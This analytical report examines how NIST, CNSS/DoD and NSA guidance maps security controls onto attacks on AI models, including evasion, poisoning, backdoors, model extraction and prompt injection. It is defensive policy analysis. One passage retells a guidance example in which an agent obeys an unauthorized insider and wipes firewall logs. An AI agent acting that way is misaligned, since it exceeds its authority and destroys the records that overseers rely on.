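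SC-7(10) requires an organization to prevent exfiltration and to test whether it has succeeded. In an ordinary system, this means stopping someone from sending a database out of the network. The word "prevent" is harder to apply to a model, which can also reveal information through its normal answers. In its draft, NIST expects conventional IT methods to prevent much of the exfiltration during training, but says that once the model is deployed, protections must also keep its algorithms and training data from leaking through use of the application.

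No classifier that answers queries can meet this standard completely, because an attacker learns a little from every verdict about how it separates honest applications from fraudulent ones. The permit office can slow extraction by limiting the number of queries or returning less detail. An assessor would have to decide how slow is slow enough, or fail every model that gives useful answers. NIST offers no threshold, and how often to test depends on how sensitive the data is and how important the system is. NIST also supports the entry with a statement from the taxonomy that attackers can extract more when they already know more, but that statement is about generative models and may not hold for the predictive models the overlay covers.

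SA-15(1) is the most promising of the four because it could give the authorizing official a number. It requires developers to define quality metrics at the start and show that they have met them. NIST's discussion says these metrics can include benchmarks for resilience against known types of attack. For example, the permit office might require that the classifier still catch 90 percent of a set of fraudulent applications after a tester has had a thousand queries to find ways to disguise them. The metrics could also cover accuracy and bias, but evasion is the only attack NIST cites here.

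The weakness is that the organization chooses its own metrics. A developer under pressure could set the threshold at 50 percent, or test only against attacks the model is known to withstand, and still have evidence of meeting the metric. NIST adds that models "are not expected to be deployed" unless they meet the metrics. This would be a strong condition if it were in the requirement, but NIST put it in the discussion, which is not binding.

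### What the eleven controls would change

The same limitation runs through all the worked examples. The table lists them with the attacks that NIST cites for each.

| Control | Subject | In the moderate baseline | Attacks cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-6 | Least privilege | Yes | Data poisoning, model poisoning |
| CM-2 | Baseline configuration | Yes | Targeted poisoning, model poisoning |
| CM-4 | Analyzing the impact of changes | Yes | Evasion |
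| RA-5 | Vulnerability scanning | Yes | Targeted poisoning, model poisoning |
| SI-4(2) | Automated real-time monitoring | Yes | Model extraction |
| SA-11(2) | Threat modeling by developers | No | Data poisoning, evasion, supply-chain attacks |
| SA-15(1) | Quality metrics | No | Evasion |
| SA-15(8) | Reuse of threat information | No | Evasion |
| SC-5(3) | Monitoring for denial of service | No | Model extraction |
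| SC-7(10) | Preventing exfiltration | No | Model extraction, membership inference and other privacy attacks |
| SI-3(8) | Detecting unauthorized commands | No | Model poisoning |

Five of the eleven controls are in the moderate baseline. NIST adds to the discussion of all eleven and proposes a parameter value for one, RA-5. It changes none of their requirements, although its method allows it to.

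The six controls outside the baseline matter most to an assessor, because an agency that adopts the overlay has to implement them and the assessor has to check them. The agency already had to meet the five baseline controls, and their requirements stay the same. The new discussion will probably help an assessor ask better questions about them, for instance about the account that the training pipeline uses, but the assessor can't fail an agency only for ignoring a suggestion there. The suggestions are also often mildly worded. For AC-6, CM-2 and RA-5, NIST says that organizations "consider" the AI-specific measures, so an agency could comply by recording that it considered them and decided against them.

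NIST has a good reason for leaving the requirements alone, since assessors can keep using SP 800-53A, its existing guide to assessing controls, and agencies do not have to learn a second set of rules. Pillitteri described the approach as "not a rip and replace," according to Washington Technology. The drawback is that almost everything specific to AI in the draft is advice. The overlay can add controls that the baseline leaves out and explain controls that do not mention models. Judging by these eleven controls, it does not yet supply any that the catalog lacks.

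Some of the matches between controls and attacks also need correction. NIST cites model extraction for SC-5(3), although that control is about denial of service. Its discussion of SI-4(2) describes monitoring that detects poisoning and evasion but cites only model extraction. None of the eleven entries cites backdoor poisoning by its own identifier, .023. An agency that searched the overlay by attack identifier would miss relevant controls, though NIST could easily fix this before it publishes a draft.

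Matching controls to an attack depends heavily on judgment, as a comparison with *SAFE-AI* shows. For evasion, MITRE's *SAFE-AI* (Kressel et al.) lists AC-2(12), AC-4(15) and SI-10, which cover account monitoring, information flow and input validation. NIST's worked examples for the same attack are CM-4, SA-11(2), SA-15(1) and SA-15(8). The two lists have no control in common, though both draw on the same catalog. MITRE's controls act while the system is in use, whereas NIST's cover how developers build and test the model and how changes to it are handled. NIST's choice seems better, because an evasive application passes most input checks, while testing during development can at least measure how often such applications get through.

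The eleven controls are illustrations, and NIST says its list is incomplete. It names another 48 controls and enhancements for possible inclusion, which would make 59 in all. SI-10 is among them, so the two lists for evasion may yet overlap. The 48 also include continuous monitoring, penetration testing, component provenance and differential privacy, which is SI-19(6). Four come from the family on processing personal information, which *SAFE-AI* left out. Neither NIST nor MITRE includes anything from the incident response family. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency have issued ten voluntary practices for AI incidents. Those are for developers of frontier models whose agents misbehave during training or evaluation, so they would be of limited use to an office responding to an evasion attack on its classifier.

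At the workshop, NIST asked whether there was a "magic number" of controls beyond which an overlay becomes too large to use. Many of the 59 controls, such as AC-3 (access enforcement), are already in the moderate baseline, and the overlay would only add guidance to them.

### Moderate impact and an existing security program

NIST assumes that every system under the overlay has a moderate impact rating, but the harm that predictive AI can do varies widely. A model that predicts when office printers will break down might well be low-impact, while one that predicts failures in air-traffic radar might be high-impact. An agency that adopted the overlay for the printer model might lack some of the ordinary controls that NIST assumes are in place. An agency that adopted it for the radar model would have those controls and more, but the overlay would not cover how to apply the additional ones to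 a model. NIST says it will revisit the assumption, and at the workshop it asked participants what could replace it.

NIST may include an enhancement without the control it strengthens, assuming that the organization has already implemented that control. This assumption is not always safe. SA-17(3), one of the 48 candidates, strengthens SA-17, which covers the design of a developer's security architecture. SP 800-53B puts SA-17 only in the high baseline, so an agency with a moderate system could receive the enhancement without ever having implemented the control.

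The overlay also relies on a working security program, with policies, access management, monitoring and a process for deciding how much risk to accept. This is reasonable for federal agencies, which FISMA requires to have such a program, but harder on small organizations outside government that might want to use the overlay. NIST reported that participants in the January workshop wanted more help with implementation, particularly for smaller organizations and those already overwhelmed by AI adoption.

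NIST's most doubtful assumption, in its entries for SA-11(2), SA-15(1) and SA-15(8), is that developers apply the same methods whether they work inside the system's authorization boundary, elsewhere in the organization or for an outside vendor. A permit office that trains its own classifier can produce the threat model and the test results. If it buys one, it may get only the vendor's summary and have no way to repeat the tests, which leaves the assessor with much less evidence for the same requirement.

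### Two business workflows

NIST chose two business workflows to illustrate the predictive overlay. The first is predictive maintenance, in which a model analyzes proprietary sensor data from equipment, predicts failures and creates work orders. The organization updates the model based on the maintenance the equipment actually needed. The second is recruitment, in which a model scans résumés, predicts which candidates will succeed and does the initial screening. The organization updates this model after interviews and hires, and its input comes from the public. Each workflow covers both a model on the organization's premises and one in a third party's cloud. The concept paper had treated these combinations as four separate cases.

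The workflows are a sensible pair because they give an attacker very different opportunities. To deceive the maintenance model, someone has to tamper with a sensor or get into the data pipeline, and conventional access controls help a great deal against both. To deceive the hiring model, a job applicant only has to submit a résumé. If the applicant is hired, that résumé may become training data, so the same document can be used for evasion and later for poisoning. The permit office is in much the same position as the recruiter.

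So far NIST has made little use of this difference. It says it tailors the selected controls to each use case, but none of the eleven worked examples mentions sensors, work orders or résumés. The discussion of AC-6, for instance, would read the same for credit scoring or weather forecasting. NIST asked at the workshop what role real-world examples should play, since it usually avoids detailed prescriptions. It could use them to state, for each control, which workflow the control protects well and which it barely protects.

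### Whether SP 800-53 needs new controls

In the outline, NIST invites suggestions for new controls or enhancements that SP 800-53 does not contain. In its workshop questions, NIST asked whether the overlay, the catalog itself or separate resources should address any AI risks that the catalog handles badly, and how to keep the catalog stable while AI risks change quickly. On the day NIST released the outline, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, published a request for information about the security of agents, whose topics included possible gaps in existing cybersecurity approaches.

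One argument for waiting to change the catalog is that every federal system draws on it, so a control written for this year's attacks could burden agencies long after the attacks have changed. An overlay is easier to revise. NIST already has the power to reword a requirement inside the overlay, and could, for example, make SA-15(1) require a measured success rate for adaptive attacks. This would bind the agencies that adopt the overlay without changing the catalog. The argument against relying on the overlay is that other agencies would have no such obligation, even if they run exactly the same kind of model.

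On 9 November, NIST (2026) also released a draft by Maia Hamin of the next edition of its attack taxonomy. The draft focuses on agents and adds an index of attacks on them. Comments are open until 18 December 2026. The index should help with IR 8605D, because NIST's method begins with a list of attacks and the 2025 edition has no separate index for agents. The predictive overlay cites identifiers from the 2025 edition, so NIST will have to check that they still match those in the new one.

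### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST is also developing a document that is easy to confuse with the overlays. On 16 December 2025 it published a preliminary draft of the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, IR 8596 (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). The profile is based on the Cybersecurity Framework, which describes results that any organization should aim for, such as knowing what equipment it has. The overlays are instead based on SP 800-53, which specifies safeguards for a system.

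An overlay deals only with securing AI systems, while the profile also covers using AI for cyber defense and resisting attackers who use AI. For each outcome in the framework, the profile proposes a priority from 1 to 3 in each of these three areas, along with sample considerations and references. The head of security at the permit office's department could use it to decide whether to spend next year's budget on protecting models or on detecting AI-written phishing. It does not specify what an assessor should check in the fraud classifier, and the office could not cite it in place of a control in its security plan.

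NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a working session in the spring, counts more than 1,400 comments on the draft profile. Participants at the January workshop asked for more examples involving agents, consistent terminology, and guidance on testing AI systems. They also asked NIST to avoid guidelines so specific that new technology would soon make them obsolete. This is hard to reconcile with the request for help with implementation, and may be a reason to keep the profile general and put the detail in the overlays. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2026), in *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*, list AI attack surfaces and the stability of the profile among the workshop's main themes.

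In May, Pillitteri expected the next version in the summer. In August, NIST's page for the *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* by Megas, Patrick and Snyder (2026) still listed IR 8596 as a draft. NIST's January roadmap includes an initial public draft, a third workshop and possibly a second public draft before the final version.

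## The Pentagon's 2025 tailoring guide and the rules for national security systems

NIST's overlays start from the moderate baseline for civilian systems. Intelligence, military and classified systems start from baselines set by the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), an interagency body whose secretariat is at the National Security Agency. The committee's instruction on selecting controls, CNSSI 1253, uses NIST's catalog but has a different method for rating systems and adds controls to NIST's baselines. The Defense Department applies these rules to all the systems it runs, and in 2025 it issued a guide to using the controls on AI.

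### Three ratings instead of one

Civilian agencies choose a baseline by the highest of a system's three ratings. CNSS's *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems*, the July 2022 edition of CNSSI 1253, has agencies keep all three. They write the ratings as three letters, so M-M-H means moderate confidentiality, moderate integrity and high availability. CNSS reasons that separate ratings let it assign controls more precisely, which leaves agencies with less tailoring to do.

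A table for each family of controls shows which controls apply at each rating. Each row has nine cells, for low, moderate and high under each of the three properties. An agency starts with every control marked in the cells that match its system's ratings. An X means the control comes from NIST's baselines, and a plus sign means CNSS added it. CNSS adds many controls because it assumes that insiders threaten these systems and that advanced attackers are targeting them and may already have broken in.

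Suppose an Army maintenance unit uses a model to predict from sensor readings which helicopter parts are about to fail. The readings would tell an enemy little, so the unit rates confidentiality low. A missed failure could bring down a helicopter, so it rates integrity high. If the model goes offline, the mechanics can go back to replacing parts on a fixed schedule, so it rates availability low. The system is rated L-H-L, which gives the following results for some of the controls relevant to models.

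| Control | Subject | Ratings that call for it | Required for the helicopter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SI-7 | Integrity of software and information | Integrity moderate or high | Yes |
| SI-10(5) | Accepting input only from trusted sources | Integrity high | Yes |
| SI-15 | Filtering output | Integrity moderate or high | Yes |
| SC-7(10) | Preventing exfiltration | Confidentiality at any level | Yes |
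| SC-5 | Protection against denial of service | Availability at any level | Yes |
| SC-5(3) | Monitoring for denial of service | Availability moderate or high | No |
| SR-4(3) | Validating components as genuine | None | No |

A civilian agency would have to rate the same system high overall. Its initial set of controls would then include SC-12(1), which keeps information available when someone loses an encryption key, because that enhancement is in NIST's high baseline. CNSS assigns it only to systems rated high for availability, so the helicopter unit can leave it out.

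SI-10(5) is in none of NIST's baselines, but it suits this model unusually well because the unit knows which sensors should supply the data. The permit office, by contrast, has to accept input from applicants it has no reason to trust. CNSS requires SC-7(10), a control on exfiltration, at all three levels because of insiders and advanced attackers, so a low confidentiality rating does not remove it.

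Like the single civilian rating, the separate ratings still measure only harm. The CNSS tables have a column marking the controls relevant to MITRE's ATT&CK, which gives agencies some help in thinking about attackers. They have no such column for ATLAS, so they don't help an agency decide which controls to add for a model.

CNSS also fills in many of the blanks that NIST leaves to each organization. For SI-10, the input validation control, it requires checks on all inputs to web and database servers, and on any other input that might carry an exploit that runs code or overflows a buffer. An applicant's letter uploaded through a web form clearly falls into the first category. But the second category suggests that CNSS had malicious code in mind, and an assessor who looks only for code will pass a letter with hidden instructions in plain English.

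An agency can remove a control if the risk it addresses does not exist, or substitute another control. It may not remove a control just because it cannot satisfy it. In that case the control still applies, and the agency has to record the gap and the associated risk. This rule is awkward for AI, where an agency may be unable to satisfy a control because nobody knows how, but it keeps the gap visible to the authorizing official.

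### How overlays attach

CNSS publishes each overlay as a separate attachment to an appendix of the instruction. Each overlay contains questions that an agency uses to determine whether the overlay applies. If it does, the agency applies it at the start of tailoring, before making its own changes. The overlay may be stricter or more lenient than the baseline. If two overlays conflict, the authorizing official and the senior privacy official resolve the conflict with those responsible for the system and its information.

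An agency that handles classified information, for example, needs the overlay for classified systems because CNSS leaves the special problems of such information out of its baselines. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Authorizing Official Program Guidance Documents* cites the overlay as Attachment 5.

The instruction also lists overlays for space platforms, intelligence, privacy and connections between security domains. None of these is for AI, and the references in the Defense Department's 2025 guide don't include a CNSS overlay for AI either. One may still exist, because CNSS can issue an overlay without revising the instruction and keeps overlays marked "For Official Use Only" on a restricted website.

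### The guide's threats and controls

In an October 2023 memorandum, the Defense Department told its organizations to use the controls in CNSSI 1253 for all systems, including those that are not national security systems. If a military base ran the permit office's system, it would rate the system M-M-L (moderate confidentiality, moderate integrity, low availability). Its baseline would already include AC-6(8), which restricts software from running with more privilege than its user, because CNSS requires that enhancement at every level of confidentiality and integrity. A civilian office has to add it by tailoring.

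The baseline would also include SC-7(10), which NIST's predictive overlay would add for civilian agencies. But it would not include SA-15(1), on quality metrics, which CNSS does not require at any rating.

The department's main advice on AI is its *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*. The first version dates from July 2024, and DoD (2025) released version 2 on 14 July 2025. DoD divides an AI system into the model and an "infrastructure layer", which hosts the model and provides computing power, storage, networks and security monitoring. According to DoD, the most significant change in version 2 is a set of controls to consider when assessing the model itself.

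These controls are in Appendix B, which covers four phases of a system's life. Each phase has two tables. The first describes threats, drawn mostly from ATLAS, and gives one general response to them all. The second lists controls and marks whether each applies to the infrastructure, the model, or both.

| Phase | Threats | Controls and enhancements listed |
|---|---|---|
| Design and acquisition | 1 | 15 |
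| Development | 4 | About 200 |
| Deployment and use | 23 | About 120 |
| Monitoring | 3 | 5 |

DoD does not match individual threats to individual controls. It lists evasion among 23 threats in deployment, along with cost harvesting, denial of service and physical access, and gives one list of about 120 controls for all of them. Kressel and colleagues' mapping in *SAFE-AI* is uneven, but it shows which controls are supposed to help against evasion.

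Suppose a disgruntled technician in the helicopter unit relabels some training records so that the model learns to treat a failing gearbox as healthy. NIST would call this data poisoning. DoD calls it "model poisoning", a term that also covers inserting new data and altering the learning process or the model. According to the threat table, such changes can remain hidden until a particular input triggers them. The table's general recommendation is to secure the training environment with configuration control, identification and cryptography, and to monitor training so that the model learns from the correct data.

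The next table lists the 200 or so controls for development. The unit can narrow them down using the main text on model development, where DoD singles out a handful for algorithms and training data. These cover integrity checks (SI-7), code review (SA-11(1)), the supply chain (SR-8), audit log review (AU-6) and monitoring (SI-4).

Under SI-7, the unit could detect the technician's changes if it had recorded a cryptographic fingerprint of the clean records, because the altered ones would no longer match. If the unit took the fingerprint after the change, the poisoned records would pass as genuine. The audit logs might show who edited the labels and when, if someone reviewed them with tampering in mind. SA-11(1) would not help, because the technician changed no code. SR-8 covers suppliers notifying their customers of problems, which might help with purchased data but not with an insider.

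The long list includes better safeguards. CM-5(4) requires two people to approve a change, so the technician would need an accomplice or a careless colleague. AC-6 could keep the technician from writing to the training records at all. DoD lists both controls for models but doesn't single out either in its discussion of poisoning, so a team that relied on the shorter selection could easily overlook them.

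The lists have some odd gaps. SI-7 appears for development but not for deployment, although the deployment threats include erosion of the model's integrity. SC-7(10) appears in neither list, although extracting the model and exfiltrating information through its interface are also deployment threats. The department's systems will often have both controls because CNSS puts SI-7 in the baseline at moderate integrity and SC-7(10) at any confidentiality rating. The gaps are dangerous mainly if a team treats the appendix as a complete set of controls.

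On the other hand, DoD includes the incident response family, which neither MITRE nor NIST draws on. DoD's deployment list covers incident training, testing, handling and monitoring, and marks several of these controls for the model as well as the infrastructure. If the helicopter model starts missing failures, someone should know whom to tell and how to take the model out of use.

Other entries seem less considered. For models, DoD lists all 33 enhancements to SA-8, the control that covers engineering principles. One is "Reduced Complexity," but DoD does not explain how a neural network with millions of parameters would satisfy it or what evidence an assessor should accept.

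### From the model to the authorizing official

The infrastructure layer goes through the usual framework and needs an ATO. The model does not need its own ATO and instead goes through Assess Only, the department's process for technology below the level of a full system. The version for models is called Assess and Incorporate. The team identifies the security requirements that apply to the model, tailors them and assesses the model against them. It then adds the results to the security package of the system that will host the model. A security control assessor reviews the package, and the authorizing official makes one decision covering both the system and the model.

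The route is the same whether the model runs on a server in the unit's own building, in a commercial cloud, in a weapon or on a small device in the field, but the department authorizes these hosts differently. For a cloud service, the authorization depends partly on the sensitivity of the data, which the department grades by impact level. If a field device has no ATO of its own because it too went through Assess Only, the model's evidence goes into the package that contains the device's assessment.

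This evidence, which DoD describes in several places, includes the source of the model, how its developers trained it, a software bill of materials (a list of the software components), scan results, and security test results. The package should also include records of how the team acquired and changed the model, and a recommendation on how to categorize it. It should include the broader results of testing the model too, because DoD wants performance figures to inform the decision even though it does not hold authorizing officials responsible for performance.

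For the helicopter model, neither the bill of materials nor a scan would show whether the technician had poisoned the training records. DoD seems too optimistic when it says that identifying CVEs, flaws in the public list of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, helps officials reach a "full understanding" of the risks of using a model.

The official could learn more from testing. DoD calls for tests of AI in realistic, contested environments and lists penetration testing among the controls for models in development. But it does not specify which attacks the testers should try or how well the model has to withstand them. It recommends that the team work out with the authorizing official the exact requirements the model must meet before it can move to the next phase.

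DoD pays more attention to how security fixes and models affect each other. If an infrastructure scan finds high or critical issues, administrators have to keep hardening the infrastructure. Data scientists then retest the model, because a change to the underlying software could alter how the model works. Conventional security teams might well skip this retest, since the model file has not changed.

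Assessing the model separately avoids repeated work. If five bases want the helicopter model, each can reuse the same evidence, a practice DoD encourages and calls reciprocity. But a model's danger depends heavily on the system around it. A model that only advises mechanics is much less dangerous than the same model with permission to cancel inspections, even though its file and bill of materials are identical.

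DoD partly deals with this problem. An organization that reuses someone else's evidence must check that it meets the requirements of the new use. If an AI system exchanges data with systems outside its authorization boundary, the parties need an agreement that describes the connection, partly so that the organization's defenders don't mistake the AI system's activity for an intruder's. Still, the assessment can cover only the permissions the team knew about at the time, so the authorizing official should ask what the model can do in this particular host.

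### New models and old weaknesses

Adding a model to an authorized system typically does not require a new authorization. The cybersecurity team must establish that the model won't introduce unacceptable risk, and DoD also wants vulnerability and code scans each time. If the system's "risk posture" changes, it should get a new authorization, though the authorizing official makes the final decision.

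DoD does not define a change in risk posture, so the term is open to interpretation. The helicopter unit could reasonably install a new version trained on the same sensors without a new decision. If the new version could also cancel inspections, it should go back to the official for a new decision. Most cases will fall in between, such as when the unit buys a replacement model from a different supplier and connects it in the same way.

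Retraining is harder still. DoD recognizes that updates to training data may change a model while it is in operation, and it wants organizations to define the conditions for retraining before deployment. It also points out that the attacks a model is exposed to depend on when it stops learning. This goes further than MITRE, which left the monitoring step of the framework largely as it was. But DoD does not say when a retrained model counts as a new one, so the unit could retrain every month without the question of authorization ever coming up.

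A continuous ATO, which an organization maintains through constant monitoring and active defense, might suit such models better. DoD already has criteria for software teams that want one, but as of July 2025 it had not yet defined criteria for AI systems.

The plan of action and milestones, which the authorizing official receives, is the main record of unfixed weaknesses and the dates for fixing them. If the team can't fix a finding before deployment, the official may refuse authorization or use the plan to justify going ahead, and the justification has to note the remaining risks. A system without enough evidence, or one whose team skipped steps, can get only a limited authorization with conditions. An official may even accept the risk of not monitoring an AI system, but this requires an entry in the plan and a formal exception to policy.

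The plan works well for a missing patch, which has an owner and a due date, but poorly for a weakness such as evasion, which has no complete fix to schedule. DoD says teams must use the plan to track and close any unmitigated risks left by tailoring, but elsewhere it allows for residual risks that nobody can remediate. A team with such a risk could close the entry by adding a filter that does little. It would be more honest to leave the entry open and describe what limits the damage, such as mechanics still inspecting every gearbox after a set number of flying hours.

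### How much force the guide has

DoD describes the guide as "tailoring guidance and best practices." Programs decide which of the listed controls are appropriate and feasible, and organizations may adjust the guide to their missions. The guide is not retroactive, though DoD wants organizations to apply it in their annual reviews of controls. The binding rules are mainly in the department's instructions 8500.01 and 8510.01 and in CNSSI 1253. ai.mil's *Risk Management*, a page of resources from the department's AI office, links to instruction 8510.01 but does not list the guide.

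How binding each entry in Appendix B is therefore depends on whether CNSS already requires the control. AC-6(8) is in the baseline of every system, so a program has to implement it or justify leaving it out. SR-4(3), which covers checking that components are genuine and unaltered, is one of the few controls that directly address a tampered model, but it is in no CNSS baseline. Neither is SI-20, which plants markers in data so that an organization can tell if someone has removed the data. DoD lists both for models, under a column heading that includes the word "Baseline," but a program can leave them out without recording a deviation from its CNSS baseline.

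The guide also doesn't set a standard for the evidence. DoD writes that there is "no one-size-fits-all answer to what cybersecurity criteria is sufficient". This is probably true, since a model that sorts mail and one that guides a vehicle should not have to pass the same tests. But without a standard, two officials could both follow the guide, look at the same results for the same model, and reach opposite decisions. DoD could make decisions more consistent without a universal standard. For example, it could require every package to list which attacks the team tried and how often they worked, and let the official decide what rate is acceptable.

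The department had already acknowledged this kind of looseness in 2024, when its chief information security officer, David McKeown, told a forum about an AI overlay his team had developed. It covered training data, inputs, outputs and models, and was less prescriptive than the department's other overlays. He told Federal News Network it was "a little bit more vague about what to look for", but a start. It isn't clear whether this overlay became the first version of the guide. McKeown had a reason to keep new rules light, as he said at the same forum that people already "despise" the department's compliance guidance, MeriTalk reported.

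Version 2 of the guide is more specific about which controls to consider. It names them and marks which are for the model, but it is still vague about what most of them mean for a model. NIST's outline has only eleven controls worked out, but it includes some discussion of how each applies to models and training pipelines. For now, a program could use DoD's lists to choose controls and NIST's discussion to interpret them, at least for the few that appear in both.

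In July 2026, DoW CIO's *Library*, the policy page of the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, still listed the guide, without a version number, and instructions 8500.01 and 8510.01. CSIAC's *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (2025), from a Pentagon-sponsored information center, still included CNSSI 1253 in November 2025. These listings show that the documents remained in use, but not whether the department has revised their text, so a program should check the edition before citing a particular control.

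## The NSA's security guidance for AI and its weight in accreditation

Officials who authorize military and intelligence systems also get advice on AI from the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign signals intelligence and helps protect national security systems. NSA publishes most of this advice as cybersecurity information sheets, usually with allied agencies. The sheets are not binding by themselves, but their recommendations can become requirements for accreditation, an older term for authorization that is still common in defense.

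### The center and its new name

Gen. Paul Nakasone, then director of the NSA, announced an AI Security Center on 28 September 2023. The Associated Press' *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023) reported that the US was increasingly building AI into its defense and intelligence systems. Nakasone said the NSA had to understand the vulnerabilities of AI systems and the foreign intelligence threats to them. Breaking Defense's *NSA chief announces new AI Security Center* reported that he also wanted to keep foreign actors from stealing American AI.

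The center combined several of NSA's existing AI security activities, according to an article on the 315th Airlift Wing's website. SecurityWeek's *National Security Agency is Starting an Artificial Intelligence Security Center* reports that Nakasone placed it in the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, where NSA works with private industry and international partners. This placement probably explains why most of the center's publications carry the names of several governments and address companies as well as agencies.

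The center is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center. NSA still used the old name on 20 May 2026, and the new one appears in a joint document of 16 October, so the change probably followed the executive order of 29 September. On its *Super Intelligence Security Center* page, NSA defines the center's subject as protecting AI systems "from learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing." Learning the wrong thing corresponds roughly to poisoning, doing it to evasion and prompt injection, and revealing it to attacks that breach confidentiality.

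A planned 2026 executive order would have made NSA responsible for classified evaluations of frontier models, but President Trump called off the signing a few hours beforehand, after lobbying by technology executives, according to The Record's *NSA selects new leads for cyber posts*.

### Deployment and data

In April 2024, the NSA published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, co-written with the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four allied governments. The guidance is intended for defense contractors and owners of national security systems who run AI that someone else built (NSA, 2024). It does not cover an agency that only uses a system someone else operates, such as a subscription chatbot.

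NSA linked the recommendations to the Cybersecurity Performance Goals, a minimum list of practices from CISA and NIST, rather than to SP 800-53. Its later sheets on data, supply chains and agents don't give control numbers either, so a program has to match their recommendations to SP 800-53 controls on its own. The matches below are therefore judgments.

The NSA recommends requiring two people to act together before anyone can access a model's weights, the parameters it learned in training. This closely matches AC-3(2), on dual authorization, which is in none of NIST's baselines. The NSA also recommends taking a cryptographic hash of every release of a model and keeping the hashes in a secure vault. The obvious match is SI-7, on integrity, which is in the moderate baseline, but an agency could satisfy SI-7 while storing the hash beside the model, where an intruder could replace both.

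NSA also advises organizations to inspect an imported model in a separate, secure zone before running it on their network, using scanners for malicious code if suitable ones exist. CM-4(1), which covers testing changes in a separate environment, matches this advice well, but only the high baseline includes it. Like the scans under RA-5, this inspection would be of little help against a backdoor learned in training.

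No control closely matches the recommendation to hinder model inversion by having a model's interface return only the data needed. AC-23 is the closest, since its discussion suggests limiting queries and the kinds of answers they get. However, it was written for databases, so an assessor could reasonably conclude that it does not apply to a model.

The sheet is now dated. It mentions prompt injection briefly, as an example of what input validation should reduce, and has no advice specific to agents.

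NSA released a second sheet, *AI Data Security* (2025), on 22 May 2025. It covers the data that organizations use to train and run AI, and it adds civilian agencies and critical infrastructure to the intended readers. It cites SP 800-53, but mainly as further reading on general security.

The NSA recommends that whoever changes a dataset sign the new version with a digital signature that a quantum computer could not forge. AU-10, on proving who performed an action, fits the recommendation to sign changes and is in the high baseline. SC-13, on cryptography, is in every baseline and has a blank where an agency could specify the type of signature. In the helicopter unit, a signature could show that the disgruntled technician had relabeled the training records, but not that the new labels were false.

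NSA also wants organizations to consider requiring suppliers to formally certify that their datasets and models are free of known compromised data. No control closely matches this, although organizations could use SA-4, on acquisition, to write the requirement into a contract. The word "known" weakens the certification considerably, because a supplier that had never looked for poisoned data could sign it honestly.

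A third recommendation, to monitor for data drift, has no close match either. Drift is a gradual change in the data a system receives, which makes the model less accurate over time. The NSA suggests that slow changes probably indicate drift and abrupt ones probably indicate an attack. This is a reasonable first guess, but a patient attacker could exploit it. A fraud ring that added a few applications each month would produce a slow change, and its backdoor might not affect the classifier's measured accuracy.

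### Supply chains and agents in 2026

NSA's next major sheet, on supply chains, appeared in March 2026, according to CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities*. The Australian government published it, and NSA and six other foreign and allied agencies endorsed it. One of them, New Zealand's cyber agency NCSC-NZ, hosts it as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*.

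The guide recommends an AI bill of materials, which lists a model's components and the sources of its training data. CM-8, on component inventories, covers the components and is in every baseline. SR-4 extends to the origin of associated data but is in no baseline. The guide also recommends file formats that contain only weights, because some other formats can carry code that runs as soon as someone loads the model. SC-18(4) is a fairly close match because it prevents the automatic execution of mobile code, which arrives from elsewhere and runs without installation. This control is also in no baseline, and to apply it here an assessor would have to realize that a model file can carry such code.

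Another suggestion is to prune, compress or fine-tune a model before use, which can break up malware hidden among the weights but often makes the model perform worse. No control closely matches this. The altered file would no longer match the supplier's hash, so the agency would have to record a new hash for its own integrity checks.

Unlike the earlier sheets, the guide links most of the deliberate attacks it describes to NISTAML identifiers. NIST's outline for predictive AI uses the same identifiers, so a program could look up model poisoning in the guide and then find AC-6, CM-2, RA-5 and SI-3(8) in the outline. This links the attack to controls, but the program would still have to decide whether a particular safeguard in the guide satisfies any of those controls.

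On 30 April, the NSA announced guidance on AI agents that it wrote with the Australian Signals Directorate, CISA and the cyber agencies of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (NSA, 2026). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) recommends handling AI security within existing frameworks rather than as a separate discipline, much as MITRE and NIST do. The table compares six of its recommendations with the catalog.

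| Recommendation | Closest control | NIST baselines | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate cryptographic identity for each agent | IA-9 | None | Close |
| Use of approved tools and versions only | CM-7(5) | Moderate, high | Close, if the agency treats tools as software |
| A check of authorization at every request | AC-24 | None | Close |
| No write access to logs | AU-9 | All | Close |
| Human approval of high-impact actions | AC-3(2) | None | Partial, since it assumes two people |
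| Low-risk, non-sensitive tasks only | None | None | No close match |

One example in the guidance shows the risk of letting an agent write to logs. An organization gives an agent broad permission to write files so that it can install software patches. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, even though the insider does not belong to the privileged IT group. If the agent cannot write to the logs, this attack fails however the insider phrases the request, whereas a filter on prompts would have to recognize the request as malicious.

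Human approval is harder to fit into the catalog. AC-3(2) calls for two authorized people to approve an action, but here one person approves what a machine proposes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also suggest having several agents approve moderate-stakes actions. This adds less protection than it seems to if all the agents run on the same model and read the same malicious document.

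The restriction to low-risk tasks would have the largest effect, but the authorizing official would have to impose it. No control closely matches it, because the controls in SP 800-53 protect whatever work an agency gives a system. Taken literally, the restriction would exclude an agent that handles tax records in the permit office, and almost any agent in a system for intelligence or classified work. The restriction is therefore in tension with the NSA center's mission, which includes promoting the adoption of AI in national security systems.

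According to the guidance, reliable validation of agents can be "nearly impossible" because current evaluations can be sensitive to small changes in meaning and only partly reflect real conditions. Even when an agent tests well, an official should therefore ask what it could do if the result were misleading.

NSA issued another sheet on 20 May, about the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools and data.

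In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents, from preparation to reporting. According to the National Law Review, their definition of an incident covers significant actions that an agent was not instructed to take, but treats actions caused by prompt injection or an intentional backdoor as instructed by an attacker.

### Advice and binding rules

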